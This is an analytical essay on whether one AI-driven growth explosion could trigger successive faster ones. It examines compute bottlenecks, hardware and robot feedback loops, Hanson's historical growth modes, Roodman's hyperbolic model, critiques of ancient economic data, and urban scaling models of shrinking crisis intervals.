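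The other possibility is that AI becomes superb at work that computers can check quickly, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at anything else. Software would improve explosively, but the artificial researchers it produced would be little help to a company trying to fix a chip factory. The first premise would then fail even though the software explosion had happened.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

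Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued that a shortage of this computing power could end a software explosion early. It gave the example of American manufacturing, where the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.7. When this number is below 1, a fixed stock of equipment limits how fast a company can produce, however many workers it adds, whereas above 1 enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of equipment.

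Davidson replied to Epoch in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first worked out what the argument implies if companies have unlimited research labour but no additional computing power, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
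| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Most economic estimates lie in the first four rows. Davidson finds the low maximums hard to believe. With trillions of brilliant researchers, a company could design every experiment better, stop failures early, learn from smaller tests and tune every piece of code. He doubts the resulting speedup would be less than tenfold. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so figures from manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI. They also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital roughly doubled, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands.

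Davidson's best argument is that researchers need computing power only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson points out that the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer of those experiments, yet software progress hasn't slowed down.

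Neither side had a measurement from AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu tried to make one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That suggests an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no bottleneck. But experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive, and when Whitfill and Wu counted those instead, the elasticity came out at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

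The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

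Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. He expects any bottleneck to appear only after the first few orders of magnitude.

A computing bottleneck would weaken the first explosion but make a second one easier to explain. If a software explosion stalls because there isn't enough computing power to run experiments, more and better chips would restart it. The bumpy scenario is therefore more plausible if Epoch is right about the bottleneck than if computing power never runs short.

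### What extra researchers could do for hardware

The second premise is that the new researchers would speed up work on chips and robots, where experiments are slower and more expensive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a simple formula in which research effort is proportional to *C*⁰·⁷ × *P*⁰·³, where *C* is thinking, by people or AI, and *P* is the physical inputs. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending in the United States, which is about 70 percent.

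If thinking increases a thousandfold and the laboratories stay the same, the formula makes research effort about 126 times as great. That would be enough for a technology explosion even after allowing for much duplicated work. But the formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. With the table's elasticity of 0.71 and the same 70 percent share, the same increase would raise research effort only about 14-fold, and no amount of thinking could raise it more than about 20-fold. A 14-fold increase would still be enormous, but it would be much less favourable to a second explosion than a 126-fold increase, since each new generation of hardware is likely to be harder to develop than the last.

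There may also be a limit on how many researchers can usefully work on something at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. They couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers they hired, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before the next round can start. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the production line, would let more people work in parallel, but someone has to invent them first.

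Trammell's conclusion depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly than that, automating research speeds up growth but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share their notes and start with identical knowledge, so Trammell expects a large improvement when they first take over research. He still thinks a technological explosion is probable. Nobody has measured how fast the limit on parallel work is rising, even in AI research, and the robot factory suggests the limit could be tighter for hardware.

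The artificial researchers and the chip factories would also have different owners. A software explosion could happen inside one American company, while the chip industry is spread across Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. That company would have to persuade other companies and governments to use its artificial researchers.

### Weak links

Economists have the most doubts about the third premise, that physical work doesn't hold things back. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as a large number of tasks, all of them essential. If machines did every task but one infinitely well, total output would still be limited by the last task. The tasks that people still do are the "weak links".

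They applied this to American history and found that most growth came from handing more tasks to machines, which improve much faster than people. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, better machines for those tasks would have contributed little, and 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes rise toward infinity around 2060. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but an explosion comes only when the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the large gains only once machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

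These results show how much a few hard-to-automate tasks can matter, but they are less useful as a forecast. Jones and Tonetti had no record of which tasks were automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT to research it, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary. Their slower case also assumes that the future will resemble the past 70 years, when people designed all the machines, which would no longer be true in a technology explosion.

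Davidson and colleagues use a model in which progress in each field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research, and they get a very different result. When AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work elsewhere, their simulation reaches a vertical asymptote within six years. They accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that an explosion can still happen if automation spreads fast enough. The results of six years, about 34 years and no explosion by 2075 differ largely because of different assumptions about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, and there is little evidence on that outside software.

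Delays are another physical obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fixed delay of a few years between research and its results would postpone a technology explosion but not cancel it. This is right when the process runs in one direction. If every new drug takes three years to test, a tenfold increase in discoveries leads to a tenfold increase in drugs three years later. But in a feedback loop, the delay recurs in every cycle. If chips must be built before they can help design their successors, a three-year delay allows only about three generations in a decade, unless AI also finds ways to shorten the delay.

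### Whether the later loops sustain themselves

The fourth premise has stronger support. The software loop needs unusually productive research to keep accelerating, while robots that build robots can sustain rapid growth even if they never improve. Natural resources could run short, but in the past innovation has more than made up for that. Cunningham and colleagues add another loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. They expect it to be slower than the software loop. People could also block it, as when local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

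If self-replicating robots would transform the economy under almost any assumptions, they might do so without a software explosion, which also weakens the claim that one explosion would set off the other. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. So a software explosion would cause an industrial one only if it brought capable robots much earlier than ordinary engineering would.

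### Longer delays and shorter gaps

Each loop has longer delays than the one before, but a chain accelerates only if each jump comes sooner than the last. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the software loop might take a few months, while the loops beyond software may take five to 20 years.

Even a 20-year gap would be short enough for the first follow-on singularity, but the one after it is harder to judge. Suppose a software explosion happens in 2030, chip technology brings a second explosion in 2033, and robot-built factories bring a third in 2045. Counting from the Industrial Revolution, the gaps are roughly 250, three and twelve years. That would be a chain, since both later gaps are far shorter than the first, but it would be slowing down by the end.

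Forethought gives three reasons why the later loops could still become very fast. First, a large software explosion might produce technology that shortens the delays before the other loops begin, as in the rapid scenario. Second, the delays could keep shrinking once a loop is running. If the first trip round the chip production loop took four years and each later trip took half as long as the one before, the fifth would start after seven and a half years and take three months, the same as training an AI model today. Third, hardware has so much room to grow that progress would have a long time to accelerate before reaching a limit.

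They think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day, about 100 times as fast as its recent growth. Their evidence that hardware could grow this fast is the fruit fly, whose brain is a kind of computer. In warm conditions a fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population with enough food can double its number of brains about once a day.

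The comparison shows that physics allows such speed, but not that industry could reach it. The paper acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run any program people choose. Flies also find their food ready-made, while a chip factory needs purified silicon, specialised gases and machines with many thousands of parts. The speed is a theoretical limit and can't be used to estimate how soon the industrial loop would leave its slow early stage.

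According to Forethought's paper, Bostrom's fast takeoff, over minutes to days, now looks very unlikely even for software, because training a model takes about three months and computing power is limited. Even with very aggressive assumptions, a standard takeoff model consulted for the paper gave a transition lasting months.

### At the physical limits

The loops can't go on indefinitely. Together, the three have room for about 23 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute on Earth, or 32 with the sun's whole output. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, growth could continue for 32 years. If effective compute doubled every day, it would reach the same limit in 106 days. A chain whose breaks come faster and faster therefore reaches its limit sooner.

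The limits wouldn't all arrive together. Software improvements might run out first, since the software feedback loop starts earliest and runs fastest, and AI progress would then depend on hardware. Today's kind of chip has room for only about two of chip technology's six orders of magnitude of improvement, so progress in chips could also stall until someone found a replacement. Energy on Earth would be the next constraint. Growth could pause at each of these limits and then surge again, and each surge would use up one of the few remaining sources of growth.

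The estimates could be wrong by a wide margin, especially for software. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might get past Landauer's limit. Higher limits would allow more growth, or more surges, but growth would still end.

The nearest large source of energy after the sun is another star, more than four light years away. Results from machines sent there would take over eight years to arrive, even if the machines travelled at almost the speed of light and started work at once. If the gaps between explosions had shrunk to months by then, the next gap would be at least eight years long.

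## Projecting from past changes in economic growth

Robots have not yet built a chip factory, so any estimate of how fast they could do it is partly a guess. Robin Hanson instead looked at how often economic growth has changed speed in the past, and by how much. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of history as a few eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson revised the paper several times and returned to the argument in a 2008 magazine article and a 2016 book, changing some of the numbers.

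### Three growth modes

The May 2000 version uses 54 estimates of world output. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked out ancient output from population estimates. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures, which he called "forty year old speculations", with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. These are his only data from before 10,000 BC.

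He then looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of output. With logarithms, a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. Without them, the fit would have depended almost entirely on recent decades, when output was far larger.

Hanson tried two kinds of curve. The first adds several exponentials together, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A fast-growing exponential can be too small to notice for a long time before it overtakes the others and determines the overall growth rate. The second kind adds a parameter that makes each switch sudden or gradual, depending on whether the old and new economies compete or help each other. Hanson preferred the second kind. It makes the switch to farming sharp, which he found sensible because hunters and farmers competed for land, and the switch to industry gradual.

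| | Four added exponentials (May 2000) | Three exponentials with adjustable changeovers (May 2000) | Magazine article (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| Doubling time in farming | 860 years | 909 years | About 900 years |
| Doubling time in an unnamed mode from 1730 | 58 years | – | – |
| Doubling time in industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | About 15 years |
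| Speed-up at each change | About 270, 15 and 4 times | About 250 and 145 times | About 250 and 60 times |
| Doublings of output in each mode | 8.7, 7.5, 3.2, over 6.3 | 8.9, 7.6, over 9.2 | 9, 7, 10 so far |

Hanson thought the 58-year mode probably appeared only because simply adding the modes together makes the transitions between them too abrupt. His preferred curve omits it, but gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, when the world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. He attributed the difference to a slow transition that was still under way, in which the new mode would not outweigh the old one until 2020.

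### The forecast of a next mode

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up and the number of doublings before it would resemble those of the past. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998), he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. His preferred curve of May 2000 gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and in the abstract of a later version he wrote "days, not years". The longest and shortest of these figures differ more than a hundredfold, although he based them on much the same history.

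The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. That doesn't quite follow from its own numbers, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. The range fits the 2000 paper's 6.3-year doubling time better. The industrial economy had already doubled more times than the hunting or farming economy had, so by that comparison the next growth mode was overdue. Hanson treats the growth of animal brains before humans appeared as a possible earlier era. It lasted 16 doublings, and an industrial era of that length would end around 2075.

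The published article said that Hanson expected such a change. He later said this was put "a bit too boldly", and that his draft had said only that it might happen.

He also argued that a change this large would have to affect the whole economy. Farming, mining and construction are each a small percentage of a rich country's output, and even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was then less than a tenth of the American economy. But wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human workers would affect nearly everything, and factories could make them much faster than parents and schools can produce new workers. The argument doesn't depend on machines being smarter than people or redesigning themselves, so Hanson's next singularity could happen without an intelligence explosion.

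Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines that the new workers will be "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains. He expects their economy to double in less than a month and their era to last a year or two. He bases the doubling time on the historical trend and on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods. AI has since advanced without copying brains, but the growth argument depends only on cheap machines that can do most mental work.

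Hanson has said little about what would follow. In a 2016 interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he said that after a year or two something else might happen, "I know not what". His blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* goes slightly further, observing that people developed new ways to calculate and communicate around the middle of each past era: reasoning and language among hunters, mathematics and writing among farmers, and computers and digital networks in the industrial era. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but it is hard to imagine the next era without them. Ems might likewise invent a language for describing brain states, or better betting markets for pooling what they know. Hanson calls this a weak inference from three data points. It suggests at most what a later singularity might need, and does not identify what would set it off.

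### Carrying the projection further

Suppose the pattern did continue, with ten doublings in every mode and each mode 150 times as fast as the last, which is close to the speedup from farming to industry on Hanson's preferred curve. The table shows this series and a second one in which each mode is only four times as fast as the last, like the final step on his curve of four added exponentials. Both start from an industrial doubling time of 15 years.

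| Mode | Doubling time, 150-fold steps | Length, 150-fold steps | Doubling time, 4-fold steps | Length, 4-fold steps | Output at the end, compared with the start of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 5 weeks | 1 year | 3.75 years | 37.5 years | 1,000 times |
| Second | 6 hours | 2.4 days | 11 months | 9.4 years | 1 million times |
| Third | 2.3 minutes | 23 minutes | 12 weeks | 2.3 years | 1 billion times |
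| Fourth | 0.9 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 weeks | 7 months | 1 trillion times |

With 150-fold steps, the gap between singularities falls from more than two centuries to one year and then to 2.4 days. The gaps would shrink even for ems that think 1,000 times as fast as people, the typical speed in Hanson's book. They would experience the first new mode as 1,000 years, the second as less than seven years and the third as 16 days. The infinitely many later modes would all fit into the two and a half days after the first new mode ended, so the series has a vertical asymptote.

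The assumption of a constant speed-up fails first. Hanson thinks factories could manage a doubling time of roughly five weeks. But in the second mode, mines, power stations and factories would have to double in six hours, about four times as fast as well-fed fruit flies multiply. In the third, the economy would double three times in about eight minutes.

The assumption of ten doublings per mode would hold for longer. If energy use grew in step with output, it would reach about 1,000 times today's level by the end of the first mode. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times today's energy use in sunlight, and the second mode would pass that limit during its fourth doubling. The sun's entire output would be enough for about 44 doublings, or slightly more than four modes. An economy that learned to produce more with the same energy could grow further, but it would still have to build things in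 hours and then minutes.

In the gentler series, the economy would double every 12 weeks in the third mode, which factories might achieve, but the second mode would already need more energy than the Earth receives. If industry could expand into space in time, three further singularities might occur within about 50 years. This series assumes the 58-year mode was a real era, which Hanson doubted.

Hanson proposed neither series. He called an infinite succession of faster modes "quite unreasonable" and asked only whether there might be one more. Even if the economy doubled every two years in the next mode, and the mode lasted through 20 doublings, it would be over in 40 years. He didn't know how many faster modes could follow it, but thought it very likely that growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades. This is consistent with a short chain, though he didn't predict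 one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, observed that pursuing Hanson's reasoning leads to "a cascade of revolutions" and eventually an infinity.

### Whether one mode brings on the next

A series of faster growth modes is a chain only if each mode helps cause the next. The simplest version of Hanson's model has no such link, because its growth curve is a sum of exponentials that each grow independently from the beginning. As Roodman puts it, the dynamics behind farming and industry were already present in our ape-like ancestors and took different lengths of time to become visible. That can't be literally true, because an industrial economy that doubled every 15 years for two million years would have doubled more than 130,000 times.

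Hanson suggests a more believable mechanism. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a bigger economy may have more chances to discover one. Either way, growth in one mode leads to the next, and a faster mode does so sooner. If each new mode needed an economy 1,000 times as large, a farming economy would take about 9,000 years to grow that much and an industrial one about 150.

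This is the best argument for a chain in Hanson's work, but it assumes that each threshold leads to another growth mode. He argues for the next mode on the grounds that human labour is scarce everywhere, so replacing it would speed up everything. Once machines had removed that shortage, a further jump would require removing another of similar importance, and he doesn't name one.

Stuart Armstrong's *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012) raises a broader doubt. Armstrong asks whether small changes to history would alter a forecast without altering the thing being forecast. Better crops would have made farming start earlier without making brains easier to scan. If humans had descended from hibernating animals, their brains might have been easier to preserve and copy, but economic history would not have shown this. He concludes that Hanson's model fails the test and Moore's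 law passes.

One reader replied that an Industrial Revolution in ancient Greece would have shortened the farming era from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which would hardly change Hanson's forecast. This is a fair point about the numbers, but it doesn't explain what makes one era lead to another. Other readers discussed the more awkward fact that, after some two million years of hunting, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. Perhaps the end of the last glacial period made farming possible, in which case the change in climate did more than the growth of the hunting economy to determine when farming began. Another reader doubted this, because farming began far from the ice and in very different climates.

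### One smooth acceleration

Other economists see the same history as a single curve, with no need for separate eras. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed that more people have more ideas, and that better ideas let the world feed more people. Growth should therefore speed up as population rises.

Roodman developed this into a model in which the growth rate depends on output *Y*:

growth rate = *sYᴮ* + *δ* + random shocks

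Here *s* sets the overall speed, *δ* is a constant that allows for decay, and *B* measures how much a larger economy speeds up its own growth. Without decay and shocks, this is the growth equation for self-improving AI with *r* = 1 + *B*, so any *B* above zero leads to a vertical asymptote. Kremer had estimated *B* at 1.22 from the history of population. Roodman estimates it at 0.55 from output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy makes it grow about 46 percent faster. His median date for the asymptote is 2047.

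Hanson's and Roodman's readings of history are more alike than they appear, since both describe an economy whose growth rate rises steeply with its size. Over ten doublings, a *B* of 0.55 makes growth about 45 times as fast. Hanson's 2008 figures, a 250-fold speed-up after nine doublings and a 60-fold one after seven, correspond to a *B* of 0.89 and 0.84. However, the growth rate rises in distinct steps in Hanson's account and smoothly in Roodman's, so only Hanson's has steps that can be counted as singularities.

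Roodman's curve fits the past two centuries poorly. Growth was faster than the curve predicts between 1820 and 1913, and has fallen further and further below it since 1960. The predicted date of the asymptote also changes with the data. Using Roodman's data up to 2000, the model gives 2031, and adding another 19 years of data moves the date to 2047. Using De Long's figures up to 2000, it gives 2022.

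The slowdown has a good explanation. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the theory of growth through ideas, together with falling birth rates, can explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth per person in the leading economies. Once richer people began having fewer children, higher output no longer led to as many additional inventors. Machines that could do research might restore the old feedback by letting higher output produce more research again. Although this would look like a sudden break after a century of steady growth, it would return growth to its long-run curve, which contains no further break.

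Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because the energy reaching the economy is limited. When he added a natural resource that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy began to explode and then collapsed to zero. He takes the asymptote as a warning that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who think such infinities signal a coming change of regime.

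### Comparing the fits

Hanson compared a hyperbola with his own curves. The hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004, while his sum of four exponentials had an error of 1.8 percent and his preferred curve 1.7 percent. The difference is large, but each of his curves has eight adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. His hyperbola also had no random shocks. Roodman's model includes them, so a plague or a lucky century can shift the whole later path, and most of the historical figures since 10,000 BC fall close to the middle of its predicted range.

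Predicting later data is a better test of a model than fitting data already known. Using data only up to 1900, Hanson's sum of four exponentials forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred curve forecast only 22-fold growth.

The years since 2000 provide a second test. Hanson's preferred curve implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as the world moved towards the 6.3-year doubling time. According to Roodman, it doubled. An allowance for improvements in the quality of goods, similar to the one in De Long's series, would raise the actual figure to about 2.3-fold. The curve Hanson liked less, a sum of four exponentials, implies 2.4-fold. That curve has now predicted better in both tests, and its latest speed-ups were 15-fold and 4-fold. Two tests aren't conclusive, but they are evidence against treating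 a 150-fold step as typical.

### How good the ancient data are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC and found that, as far as he could tell, they all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth followed a hyperbola before the modern era. A single increase in the growth rate in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola did.

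Hanson's data have similar weaknesses. Roodman traced the estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC to a 1984 paper that seems to contain an arithmetical error. The paper assumes 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives almost ten million people. Hanson puts the population at the end of the hunting era at about four million, so if the corrected figure were right, the population would have shrunk over the previous 700,000 years, leaving no steady growth mode to measure. The corrected figure may also be badly wrong, because the density is a guess. The other early figure, 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, so it may leave out many others living at the time.

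The dispute over the farming era depends largely on how many people were alive in AD 1. Paul Christiano worked through the arithmetic in a reply to Garfinkel. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up during the farming era, as a smooth acceleration requires. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase. That is believable, so farming could have been a single period of growth at a steady rate. Christiano agreed that the AD 1 population was too uncertain to decide between the two views.

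He still preferred the smooth curve because, he argued, it needs fewer assumptions, and growth since 1500, the period with the best data, looks nothing like a clean switch between two exponentials. Garfinkel answered that hunting, farming and industrial societies differ so much that one equation is unlikely to describe them all. Farmers could accumulate animals and cleared land, which wandering hunters could not, and industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. He also doubted the shape of the curve after 1500, because potatoes and maize from the Americas had caused population growth that might never have happened otherwise.

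Garfinkel fitted Kremer's equation to population up to 1700 and estimated that *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data can't rule out ordinary exponential growth. In the same discussion, Roodman pointed out that growth can head towards infinity even if *B* is lower than Kremer's value. Most of Garfinkel's range is above zero, but that is far from showing that the true value is. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, called the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems about right.

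Archaeology may eventually help decide between Roodman's continuous acceleration and Hanson's series of distinct growth modes. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that growth sped up smoothly between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without a separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He welcomed the discovery of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. Such finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit Roodman's model just as well as Hanson's.

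### What two transitions can support

Even perfect data would contain only two changes of growth mode, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson's era of brain growth might add a third, but he concedes that brain size isn't obviously comparable with economic output.

Two past speed-ups are very little evidence, even if Hanson is right that past and future speed-ups come from the same distribution. Of any three speed-ups drawn from it, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the next has a one in three chance of falling between the two already seen, 60-fold and 250-fold. The chance that the next two both fall in that range is one in six, and the chance that the next three all do is one in ten. These figures assume that there will be three more speed-ups, so the full projection is even less likely.

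The record is better evidence that growth can change speed at all. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, but even a long-standing pace can change. A farmer in 1400 could have cited thousands of years of slow growth as evidence that growth would stay slow. Christiano concluded "maybe, maybe not" from the long-run data, and he considered even that an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

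A chain also requires the intervals between singularities to shrink. Hunting lasted about two million years before farming began, and farming lasted less than 10,000 years before industry. Industry has lasted two or three centuries, and no faster-growing era has followed it yet, so there is only one completed example of a shrinking interval.

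## Models in which crises come at shrinking intervals

Economic history contains only one completed case of a shrinking interval, but some researchers have derived a series of them from equations. The best-known such model is about cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* that a growing city needs major innovations at an ever faster rate, because each one only postpones a crisis and the next crisis comes sooner. They call these crises singularities, meaning vertical asymptotes.

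### How cities change with size

The team, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, gathered data on hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China. They found that many quantities follow the rule

*Y* = *cNᵇ*

where *N* is a city's population, *Y* is the quantity in question, *c* is a constant and *b* measures how steeply *Y* rises with population. If *b* is 1, a city with twice as many people has twice as much of it.

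| Quantity | Country | *b* | Increase when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | United States | 1.27 | 141% |
| New AIDS cases | United States | 1.23 | 135% |
| Serious crimes | United States | 1.16 | 123% |
| Total wages | United States | 1.12 | 117% |
| Housing | United States | 1.00 | 100% |
| Road surface | Germany | 0.83 | 78% |
| Petrol stations | United States | 0.77 | 71% |

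People in large cities earn more, invent more and commit more crimes per head, but they need less road. The researchers attribute this to wealth, ideas, crime and disease all spreading through contact between people, while roads and cables are shared. Life also gets faster as cities grow, and people walk about 23 percent faster in a city ten times as large. In animals, the pace of life slows with size. An elephant's heart, for example, beats more slowly than a mouse's.

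### Growth towards an asymptote

To turn these comparisons into a theory of growth, the team assumed that a city spends its resources on two things. Keeping one resident costs *R* a year, and adding a new one costs *E*. Whatever remains after upkeep pays for growth, so the population rises at the rate

*dN/dt* = (*cNᵇ* − *RN*) ÷ *E*

If *b* is below 1, upkeep eventually consumes all the city's output and growth stops, as it does in an adult animal. If *b* is 1, growth is exponential. If *b* is above 1, each resident of a larger city produces more but needs the same upkeep, so the surplus per person rises as the city grows. Once output exceeds upkeep, growth becomes faster than exponential and the population would reach infinity in a finite time. For a large city the upkeep term is negligible, and the equation is the same as the one for self-improving AI, with *b* in place of *r*.

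No city can hold or feed infinitely many people. The team expected resources to run short before the asymptote, after which the city would stagnate and collapse. The only way to avoid this is a major change, which they call an innovation, that gives the equation new coefficients and starts a new cycle of growth.

When upkeep is small compared with output, the time from the start of a cycle to its asymptote is approximately

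*t* = *E* ÷ ((*b* − 1)*c*) × *N*¹⁻ᵇ

with *N* as the population when the cycle starts. With *b* = 1.2 and the same coefficients, a tenfold larger population shortens the interval by 37 percent. The team estimated that a city of a million people would have roughly 50 years, and that the innovation would have to come sooner than that.

They checked the prediction against the history of New York, which had several periods of faster-than-exponential growth separated by brief slowdowns. The periods became shorter, as the formula requires, but the best-fitting exponent was only 1.09. At that value, a population a hundred times larger shortens the interval by just a third.

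### How much time an innovation buys

Growth in this model depends only on the current population and the coefficients, so declaring a new cycle without changing the coefficients has no effect. Suppose *b* is 1.2 and a city of one million has 50 years until its asymptote. It reaches ten million after about 18 years, with 32 years left. For a city of ten million, the formula gives a new interval of 32 years, the same time it already had left.

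To delay the asymptote, an innovation therefore has to make growth slower at a given population, for instance by raising *E*, the cost of adding a resident. It is odd to call this innovation, because innovation normally makes a city more productive, which would bring the asymptote closer. The intervals also need not shrink if innovation works this way. If it doubled *E*, the city of ten million would have 63 years before the asymptote, more than it had at the beginning. With tenfold growth in each cycle, the intervals shrink only if *E* ÷ *c* rises by less than about 58 percent each time. New York is some evidence that real changes have been small enough, but it is only one city.

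The exponent is also in doubt. The researchers mostly measured it by comparing cities of different sizes at about the same time, and *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) objects that this may reveal little about what happens to a single city as it grows. Output per person might also rise with the logarithm of population instead of a power of it. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) shows that growth would then be doubly exponential and have no asymptote, like the *A* log *A* case in models of self-improving AI. A larger city would still reach any given high growth rate sooner, so the pace would quicken even without an asymptote, but there would be no deadline.

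### Averting a singularity or causing the next

In the urban model, a city avoids each asymptote by innovating, and collapses if it doesn't innovate in time. This is nearly the reverse of the claim about AI, that one singularity would set off the next. The model's equation has no term for where innovations come from, so it can't predict that any of them will arrive.

The two ideas share one causal link. A successful innovation lets the city keep growing, but the larger city must innovate again sooner, so solving one crisis helps to bring on another. Something similar could happen in AI if progress kept running into shortages, first of chips and then of electricity, for example, and solving each shortage allowed enough growth to cause the next. But this could continue without growth ever becoming faster than its earlier trend. A series of crises at shrinking intervals would be a chain of singularities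 only if getting past each crisis also led to a lasting rise in the growth rate.

### A whole civilisation as one city

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extended the model to entire civilisations. They wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, which asks why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere when it seems to have had so many chances to arise. They propose that communications technology eventually turns a planet into one connected city, with an exponent above 1 and the same shrinking deadlines.

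Innovations take time to develop and people take time to learn, so a civilisation would eventually have less time between deadlines than it needs to innovate. Wong and Bartlett call this "asymptotic burnout". Missing a single deadline would probably return the civilisation to a simpler state. The danger also grows because a more powerful civilisation can do itself more damage, as with nuclear weapons and climate change.

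With the exponents measured in cities, burnout would take a very long time to arrive. Suppose the interval is now 50 years, a major innovation takes 10, and the coefficients stay the same. With *b* = 1.2, the Earth's population would have to grow 3,125-fold, to about 25 trillion people, before the interval fell to 10 years.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that AI could change this. People have limited time and attention for one another, while artificial agents could interact in a network that keeps growing, which might raise the exponent *b*. If *b* were 2.5, the population would only have to triple for the interval to fall from 50 years to 10. They call AI's effect on the exponent speculative and do not measure it.

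They also claim that if *b* is between 1 and 2, the intervals add up to an infinite time, so a civilisation that met every deadline could last for ever. If *b* is above 2, they write, the intervals have a finite total, so the civilisation has a definite end date however inventive it is.

Whether this is right depends on how much the population grows between innovations. The table shows this growth for *b* = 1.2 and a first interval of 50 years.

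| Cycle | Population, equal steps | Interval | Population, tenfold steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 50 years | 1 million | 50 years |
| 2 | 2 million | 44 years | 10 million | 32 years |
| 3 | 3 million | 40 years | 100 million | 20 years |
| 4 | 4 million | 38 years | 1 billion | 13 years |
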